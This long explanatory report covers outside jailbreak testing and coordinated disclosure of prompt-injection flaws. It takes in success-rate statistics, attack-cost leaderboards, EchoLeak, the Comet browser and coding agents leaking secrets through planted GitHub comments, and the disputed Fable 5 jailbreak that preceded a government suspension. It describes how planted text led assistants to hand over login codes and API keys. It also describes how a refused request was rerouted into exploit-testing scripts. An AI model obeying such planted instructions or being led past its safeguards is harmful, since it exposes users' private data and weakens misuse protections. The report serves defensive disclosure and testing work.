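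Outsiders can sometimes detect an undisclosed substitution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. Because two answers from the same model can differ by chance, the tester collects several answers to each of many prompts from the provider and the same number from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. The researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta released.

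The cause may be harmless, such as a compressed version of the model that costs less to run. It still matters for jailbreak research, because compression can change how a model responds to an attack. ndurner's results for gpt-oss varied between hosting companies, and this may have had a similar cause.

Nobody outside Anthropic has a trusted copy of Fable 5 to use as a reference, but a tester can save its answers to a fixed set of harmless prompts and compare them with its answers a month later. This can reveal that the service has changed, but not what changed or why. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that text-only tests are also weak at detecting subtle substitutions, including when a provider swaps models for only some requests. Fallback from Fable 5 works this way, so harmless test prompts would probably miss it.

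Changing a model's settings can affect its resistance to attacks as much as switching to a new model. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco with single prompts and with longer conversations. On xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in longer conversations was 44.83 percentage points lower when the model reasoned before answering. People who use a product built on Grok may not know whether the product's developer turned reasoning on.

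A tester's own tools can also change. Franco found that persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but the laboratory had switched to a newer attacking model by then. The better attacker may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because tree search succeeded less often with child-safety requests on Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than on Fable 5 (10.2%). Franco therefore defends the direction of the change but not its exact size. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker.

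Testers sometimes lose access to a hosted model before they finish. The security company 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended the model under a government order while 0DIN was still testing it.

### How many tries are enough

If a jailbreak succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that n tries all fail is:

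(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest success rate that remains plausible after n failures, a tester sets this equal to 0.05, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. After 300 failures:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. When every try fails, dividing three by the number of tries gives a rough upper limit on the rate. Supporting a claim that a jailbreak works less than once in a thousand tries would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

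An attacker needs only one success. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A tester who tried the same jailbreak ten times would have about an 82% chance of seeing all ten fail, and might wrongly conclude that it did not work.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is often doubtful. If the model always gives its most likely answer, sending the same prompt 300 times is little better than sending it once. If the provider notices the pattern and restricts the account, the later failures are not evidence about whether the jailbreak works.

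A success rate based on one try at each of many requests doesn't show how much repeated tries would help. Franco's 8.52% for tree search on Opus 4.8 comes from one search for each of 7,826 requests. If every search had an 8.52% chance of success, 30 searches for the same request would succeed at least once about 93% of the time. If 8.52% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, repeating a failed search would be useless. The truth is probably in between. Repeating the search for a few hundred of the failed requests would give a much better idea of what a patient attacker could achieve.

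Small tests support even weaker conclusions. Owiredu-Ashley reports four jailbreaks in 15 conversations, or 26.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. Jailbreaks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five with each of the other two models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owiredu-Ashley presents the experiment as a pilot and does not claim to have ranked the models.

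If a jailbreak that works 10% of the time fails ten times in a row, the provider may have fixed it, but ten straight failures would happen by chance 35% of the time even if nothing had changed. Testers need about 1,100 tries on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 4%, and few outsiders can run that many for every update.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

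FAR.AI tried to measure how much work an attacker must do, which a percentage doesn't show. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of the four products FAR.AI tested under identical conditions.

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and had a program recombine them into about 1,500 attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the team sent several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. For Grok 4.5, an attacker would need about $24 to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks and $58 to find one that worked in every area tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6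 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

The simplest way to calculate such a figure is:

expected cost = cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that work

As an invented example, suppose each candidate costs $10 to test and one in 50 is universal. An attacker would spend $500 on average to find one. If none of 1,500 candidates works, the rule of dividing by three gives a share of at most one in 500, or 0.2%, so the average cost is at least $5,000. The result for a model that resisted every candidate is therefore only a minimum, and it depends partly on how many candidates the testers tried. For this reason, $14,000 is not an estimate of what breaking Fable 5 would actually cost.

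The dollar cost of an attack is a practical measure for outside testing because it applies to the complete product, whichever layer stops the attack. It also lets testers compare products with very different defences. However, the dollar amounts leave out skill, time and the risk of losing an account, and they depend on the provider's prices. Anthropic now charges for some refused requests, including those its classifiers flag for biology, partly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This makes an attack more expensive even if the classifiers are no better.

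Fable 5's perfect record here doesn't contradict the 620 harmful answers in Franco's study, because the two tests used very different standards. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous area, while Franco counted every harmful answer, even in categories as mild as bad financial advice. Franco's most successful attacks also adapted to refusals, and Gleave says that FAR.AI deliberately did not run the hardest possible test. The results agree where the studies are most alike. In Franco's study, fixed templates almost never worked on Fable 5, and neither did attacks that sought help with cybercrime.

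F5 (2026), which sells security products, also ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. The gap between them is therefore unlikely to come only from FAR.AI's choice of attacks.

### What access to the inside adds

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers need more than the ability to ask a system questions and read its answers. It describes two further kinds of access. White-box access lets testers use the weights and internal computations to run stronger attacks, retrain the model and study why it fails. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the company built and deployed the system, including its training data, documentation and internal test results.

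The memorisation research on ChatGPT supports their argument, since researchers with access to the weights could have measured the probability of a known passage directly instead of relying on a misleading sample of output.

Newer safeguards widen the gap between what outside and inside testers can learn. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a detector on Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activity during every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model to judge. An outside tester sees only the final answer. An inside tester could also see the detector's score, which would separate attacks it caught easily from those that nearly got through. They could also switch off one layer at a time to measure how much protection each provides.

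UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it assesses companies' safeguards as well as their models' abilities. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI and its American counterpart versions of its models with and without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores. With that access, a tester can estimate the chance of getting past each layer of safeguards separately, while an outsider can observe only the combined result. The tester can also report a flaw before the public release, when the company can still change the whole design.

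Privileged access has drawbacks. The company decides who receives it and can attach conditions, and the tested version may differ from the one on sale. For example, a test with the classifiers off measures a product that the public cannot use. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results. Even then, systems are hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

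Casper and colleagues are right about claims of safety, because no number of failed attempts through an interface can show that a system has no serious jailbreak. Inside access makes such a claim easier to test but cannot prove it. However, one complete exchange can show that a product gave a dangerous answer, and the finder can obtain it without special access. Independent testing of the public product therefore remains necessary, especially when the provider chooses who gets inside access.

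### Records that make a finding checkable

A hosted model can change or disappear before anyone repeats a test, so the tester's records may become the only evidence. They should include:

- **Time and route:** the date and time of every attempt, and whether it went through an application, the provider's API, a cloud service or an intermediary.
- **Both models:** the exact version requested and the version that answered, on every turn, and whether fallback was on.
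- **Settings:** the level of reasoning, the randomness of the answers, any hidden instructions the tester added, and any tools the model could use.
- **Full transcripts:** every message and answer, including failures, empty replies and the reasons the API gave for them.
- **The attack:** the version of the attacking program and the model behind it, the limit on tries, and any attempts that the tester abandoned.
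- **The judging:** the version of each judge, its instructions and its separate votes.

Because the laboratory in Franco's study had kept the judges' separate votes, it could recalculate the results for every voting rule, from one judge to all five, without paying for a new test.

Complete transcripts contain working jailbreaks, so the tester should not publish them. Owiredu-Ashley released conversation logs, scores and the judges' reasons but withheld the attack prompts. On the day of the test, a tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If there is a dispute later, a trusted reviewer can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file has not changed, but this does not show that the tester recorded it honestly.

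Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. If someone who finds a jailbreak reports it within that time and includes the request ID, Anthropic may be able to look up the exchange, see which layer failed, and confirm which model answered.

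## Publishing prompt-injection flaws in products: EchoLeak, Comet and coding agents

Prompt injection is usually easier to prove than a jailbreak, because a researcher can show whether a stranger's text made the product hand over private data. The victims are the product's own customers, so its maker has a commercial reason to fix the flaw. Coordinated disclosure should therefore work better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, and in some ways it has. Microsoft, Perplexity, Anthropic and Google accepted reports of prompt injection in 2025 and 2026 and changed their products. But several changes blocked only the reported route to the data, and some companies told their users little or nothing.

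### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, which is the material it was working with at the time.

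Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It thanked the finders and told customers they did not need to do anything. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft also said no attacker had used EchoLeak to reach customers' data. Outsiders cannot verify this, but Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could check.

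The finders waited between 131 and 161 days, depending on when in January they sent the report, which is well over the customary 90 days. The fix alone took at least 90 days, which is slow for a hosted product. The number of defences involved may explain the delay. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the incident, describes an attack that got past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. According to the case study, the private report prevented harm. That is plausible, although nobody can know whether an attacker would have found the flaw during the wait.

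Aim Labs published an account of the attack and coined the name "LLM scope violation" for the general weakness, in which text from someone with no special access leads the model to use data that the sender has no right to see. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those products all had what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and some way to send data out. The embargo therefore hid one route into one product, while attackers could already read about the general method.

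### Comet

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that an assistant can defeat that separation when it acts with the user's full privileges on every site where the user is logged in. They work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, and found the flaw while comparing Comet with an assistant that Brave was building.

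In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page on which someone had planted instructions in a comment. Comet then disclosed the user's email address and a one-time login code, which together were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. The exchange with Perplexity in 2025 went as follows:

- **25 July:** Brave found the flaw and reported it.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix.
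- **28 July:** Brave retested Comet, found the fix incomplete and sent more details.
- **11 August:** Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish.
- **13 August:** Brave tested again, and the flaw appeared to be gone.
- **20 August:** Brave published its account.

After publication, Brave's further testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave reported the problem again and added a note to its post. Although Brave had been careful and retested twice in three weeks, it published while the flaw was still partly open. The first fix shows that a provider can respond quickly, but a quick fix may achieve little.

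Brave's later reports are less informative about repairs. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes another flaw in Comet and one in a browser called Fellou. Brave reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the Comet flaw on 1 October, and published both on 21 October. Willison pointed out that the post did not make clear whether either company had fixed its product, which is what users deciding whether to keep using either browser most needed to know.

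Brave had a commercial interest in showing that a competitor was unsafe, and 20 days is a short embargo. But publication also helped other builders. Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes to the design of such browsers:

- keep the user's instructions separate from the contents of web pages;
- check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for;
- ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email;
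- keep the assistant's browsing apart from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as the task needs.

Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. This is Sahib's own account of Brave's influence, but a private report to Perplexity alone could not have reached OpenAI.

### One kind of injection in three coding agents

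GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Its Actions service can start a program automatically when someone posts a comment or proposes a change. Many projects use Actions to run coding agents, AI programs that review or write code. These agents often have access to secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other services. On a public project, anyone can post a comment for the agent to read.

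Aonan Guan, a security engineer, worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test whether planted comments and titles could make such agents reveal secrets. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan published the details in April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control", after all three companies had confirmed the findings and paid for them.

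| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Response | Blocked one of the agent's tools | Added warnings to the agent's hidden instructions | Called it a known limitation of the design |
| CVE number | None | None | None |
| Public advisory | None | None | None |
| Other notice to users | Revised the security notes in its documentation | None reported | None reported |

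The bounties did not reflect the severity of the flaws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, which give access to a project's code. Guan confirmed it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the $100. GitHub at first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March.

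Guan complained mainly about the missing notices. Projects often stay on an old version of a tool until someone has a reason to change it. Security teams use scanners to compare installed versions with lists of known flaws, but a flaw without a CVE number or an advisory may never appear on those lists. Microsoft had published a CVE number for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to install, while the users who most needed a notice, those still running old versions of the tools, did not get one.

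Some vendors did better a few months later, when Elad Meged of Novee Security reported flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the weakness the three products share, in which one part of a product marks something as safe and a later part gives it more power than the first check justified. Meged disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and demonstrated them at the Black Hat security conference in August.

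Google had published an advisory on 24 April, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces. What appears to be the same flaw received a CVE number only on 24 June, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). Until then, a scanner that relied on CVE numbers would have missed it. Under version 3 of the CVSS scale, OSV gives the flaw 10.0, the maximum, and INCIBE gives it 7.8, so a team that repairs the highest-scoring flaws first might fix it on different days depending on which list it uses. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537*, the official record, credits Meged and another finder, tells users to install the latest version, and lists no known use of the flaw by attackers.

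Anthropic also issued a notice this time. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory for one of the Claude Code flaws to 17 June. In the advisory, copied in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code*, Anthropic told users that automatic updates had already delivered the fix and that those without automatic updates should update manually. OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs. Witts mentions no CVE number or advisory for Codex.

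The contrast between the two cases suggests that vendors issue notices more readily when they can point to faulty code and a version that corrects it. Guan's attack fits that pattern less well because Google's remedy was to give a model extra instructions. Yet a stolen key does the same damage in both cases. A vendor without a complete fix can still list the affected versions and advise users to remove secrets from the agent's reach.

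### How finders test and report

No single code of conduct covers these reports, but the better ones have several practices in common.

Finders should test on accounts and projects that they control. This matters more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because text planted on a public page may affect any stranger whose assistant reads it. Using a private page or code project avoids that. The user in Brave's demonstration was presumably one of its own testers. Meged, however, ran the agents against the vendors' own code repositories and extracted real secrets. One advantage was that the vendors had used the default settings, so they could not blame a customer's mistake. Witts does not say whether Meged had their permission. A copy of the project in Meged's own account, with the same default settings and invented secrets, would have provided nearly the same proof at much less risk to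 the vendor and to Meged.

A finder can prove a leak just as well with harmless data as with real data, by placing a long random string where the agent keeps its secrets and checking whether the same string comes out. The string could not appear by chance, so a match is evidence of a leak, just as a match with the printed book is evidence in a test for memorised text. The string should stand in for the most sensitive material the agent can reach, since vendors rate a flaw partly by what an attacker could take. For example, a finder could answer Anthropic's question about GitHub tokens by using a token with no permissions, which would not endanger any project. Real secrets are especially risky to use when the agent's output is public. Some of Guan's attacks made the agent post its secrets as a public comment, where anyone could have copied a real key.

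Retesting has to go beyond the original attack. When a vendor adds a filter for the reported text, that attack fails and the product appears fixed. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. A better retest uses new wording, other places to plant text, and other ways to get data out. Even then, a few failed attacks are weak evidence of a fix. If 20 new variants all fail, variants of that kind could still succeed about 14% of the time.

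The coding-agent cases show why this work is worth doing. Meged found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, then two more, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Guan did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's fix, so the judgement that the attack still works in principle is an informed opinion rather than a test result.

Finally, a finder should publish enough for other builders to check their own products. In the most useful example, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the company Aikido Security found the same pattern of flaw in projects that connected Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and other tools to automatic workflows. At least five Fortune 500 companies had the flaw. Aikido released search rules that let anyone scan a project for the dangerous combination of an agent, outside text and secrets. Defenders can use the rules to examine thousands of projects, and the rules don't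 depend on any particular attack wording.

A published account can do the same job in words if it states:

- what untrusted text the agent reads, and who can write it;
- what data and tools the agent can reach while it reads that text;
- how data could leave;
- which versions the finder tested, on what dates and with what settings;
- what the vendor changed, and whether the finder's new variants failed afterwards.

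None of this requires the exact wording of the attack, which only the vendor needs. Other builders can test their products with text they write themselves. Search rules also help attackers look for vulnerable projects, but anyone capable of using a leaked key could probably recognise the pattern from a general description. Defenders have many more projects to examine, so they gain more from an automated search.

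### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubted that anyone would ever fully fix prompt injection. The argument compares it to the "confused deputy", a software security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

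To limit the damage a confused model can do, he recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

This rule would have prevented Copilot, in the EchoLeak case, from using internal documents while it read a stranger's email. The finders similarly objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to reach privileged data. But employees may want an assistant because it can read a customer's email and look up the answer in the company's files. The rule makes the product safer by removing part of what people buy it for, so vendors are tempted to keep the access and improve the filter instead.

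Other writers are more optimistic about repairs, though none was responding to David C. Four months earlier, Chaikin and Sahib had said that their four measures could have prevented attacks like the one on Comet. Microsoft described EchoLeak as fully mitigated. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of Meged's findings and that Google redesigned its agent's whole system for deciding what to trust.

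Microsoft and David C disagree largely because they want to fix different problems. Microsoft's claim is about one numbered flaw in Copilot, and it can be true even if a different email would still fool the product. David C's claim is about the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it should only read, and the evidence so far supports him on that point. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

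Developers can sometimes fix a flaw completely by changing the product's design, rather than blocking a single attack route or changing the model itself. An agent that reads strangers' comments can't reveal secrets it has no access to, even if a comment deceives the model. Guan criticized Anthropic's repair because the company blocked one tool when it could have granted only the few that a security review needs. Chaikin and Sahib's proposals vary in strength. Limiting permissions is a firm barrier, but if a second model checks the first one's actions, an attacker may be able to fool both. Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action works only if the user reads the requests, and people who see many of them often stop reading.

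The belief that prompt injection can't be fixed also gives vendors an excuse not to warn users. GitHub classified Guan's finding as a known limitation of its design and issued no advisory. Guan also regards the problem as architectural, saying that the injected text "is not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process". But vendors have more reason to warn users about a permanent weakness than a temporary one. David C asks that the people responsible for a system know about the remaining risk, which requires the vendor to tell them.

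### What an embargo can achieve

Even if a vendor closes only the reported route, an embargo keeps people from copying the attack before the repair is finished. This helps because many attackers reuse what others have found. The vendor of a hosted product can also use the time to search its records for earlier attacks. David C notes that attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so failed actions by the model may reveal them. With coding agents, the useful records are often in customers' accounts, and customers won't search them until someone tells them what to look for.

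An embargo doesn't protect users from someone who independently finds a similar attack. Guan, Aikido and Meged all found ways to take secrets from coding agents connected to GitHub, and Microsoft's threat researchers reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose secrets too. When several teams find the same kind of flaw within about a year, a vendor can't assume that attackers have missed it. And if the finder tells only one vendor, the embargo doesn't help users of other products with the same weakness.

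The embargo should therefore end on a fixed date, not when the vendor declares prompt injection solved. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets such a limit for flaws Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. The default is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if sooner, with exceptions such as when a vendor is making progress. The policy does not generally cover reports to Anthropic itself. If it had applied to Guan's report, the default date would have fallen no later than 30 November 2025, more than four months before Guan published.

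Thirty days is long enough for a vendor to block a reported attack route and withdraw unnecessary permissions, as Perplexity's two-day first fix suggests, but it may be too short to redesign a product. The finder can therefore publish in two stages. On the agreed date, the finder tells users which versions are affected, what data is at risk and which permissions or features to switch off. The finder can withhold the attack details for longer if the vendor is working on a deeper change and gives a date for it. Unlike the public threatened by a jailbroken open-weight model, these users can protect themselves without a fix, for example by removing keys from a project or not letting an agent read comments from strangers.

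## The jailbreak report that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about a jailbreak led to two of Anthropic's models going offline for nearly three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government acted on their report within about a day of hearing about it. Previous disagreements between finders and vendors about the severity of prompt-injection flaws had usually resulted in a small bounty or no advisory.

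### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone. The main events of 2026 were:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released both models. Within days, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards.
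- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told government officials about his researchers' findings.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for all users.
- **26 June:** The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

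Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said were Fable 5's hidden instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said that a review of recent use had found no case of anyone getting past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

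Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 makes Anthropic's first point plausible, but neither side published records of which model had answered.

0DIN attributed the government's order to Pliny's viral post, while CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports that both Amazon's findings and another researcher's had alarmed officials. Anthropic's statements mention only Amazon's findings. The company said it understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and later identified Amazon's researchers as the source.

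### Who told whom

Only a few of these exchanges are public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, officials had described the evidence only verbally, and the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed on 30 June that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share those discussions.

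The government's fullest public account came from David Sacks, who co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology. In a post of 13 June, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak. He wrote that the administration then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

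The rest of the account comes from unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that Jassy then mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models also worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

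It is also unclear whether the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said it had. If so, Amazon was answering a question about national security. If not, it took an unresolved flaw to the government within two days of the product's release. Coordinated disclosure allows a finder to involve a third party, but normally after the vendor has had time to confirm the report and propose a fix.

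Accounts of 12 June also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That deadline would have passed at 2:30, nearly three hours before the written order arrived. Anthropic did not announce a new classifier until 30 June, so 90 minutes was far too short for a repair, and Amodei's real choice that day was whether to withdraw the model.

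The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export even when that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the requests stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

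### What the government relied on

Amazon's report was evidently important, but officials may have had other reasons to act. Semafor's sources said the government suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos or using the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

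Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave the government an occasion to impose controls that some officials already wanted.

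The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers that were never designed for publicly available AI systems, especially those that people use only through an API. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions, but wanted Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving them.

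### Whether it was a jailbreak

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and runs the company Luta Security. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the most detailed public description of the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

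Moussouris argues that the safeguards had not failed, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. A model that could not do this would be much less useful to them.

Anthropic describes the same report a little differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a good test of a patch tries to trigger the original flaw. The same script can help a defender check the patch or help an attacker prove that an unpatched system is vulnerable.

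Anthropic then tested weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the single demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no additional capability in the cases Amazon tested.

Officials were worried about what else the jailbreak might unlock. Fable 5 is built on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards keep its strongest abilities from the public. Sacks argued that any way around those safeguards was serious by definition. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, likewise treated the restriction as broken. But a real bypass can still give attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

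Anthropic's position changed during June. According to Axios, its officials told the government on 12 June that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June, Anthropic was calling it a bypass and classifying it as a "minor" jailbreak. Such jailbreaks unblock only requests within what the company calls a safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution.

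In a later list of what the classifiers should block, Anthropic classes repairing simple or already identified flaws as harmless, and finding flaws that other tools can also find as low-risk work, a large fraction of which the classifiers still block. Repairing the publicly known flaws was therefore probably acceptable all along, while finding the planted ones was probably low-risk work of this kind. Fable 5 refused one request but gave much the same information in response to another, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak. Moussouris is right that the information is valuable to defenders, but that doesn't mean the safeguards worked as intended.

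The government's main fear was that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 reveal flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. The published evidence doesn't settle this, because it covers only flaws that weaker models can also find. A better experiment would use code whose flaws Opus 4.8 consistently misses. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found them, the government's alarm would have been justified, though perhaps not its 90-minute deadline. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has published no measurements that would let an outsider check.

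Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other commercial and open models could do the same work and that Fable 5's safeguards were, if anything, too strict. Their experience with other models is relevant, but their signatures add little evidence about the report itself, since Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

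### Interests and missing evidence

Everyone who described the finding had something at stake, and outsiders could not check the central evidence from any of them.

| Party | Interest | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic; sells cloud services to companies and governments | The report, and whether the government requested the tests |
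| Anthropic | Was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion | Its comparisons with other models |
| US government | Was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models; responsible for national security | The evidence behind the order, including the suspected Chinese access |
| Moussouris | Runs a company that helps others manage vulnerabilities; sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee | Her summary of the unpublished report |
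| Pliny | Has a public reputation for jailbreaks | Which model wrote the answers |

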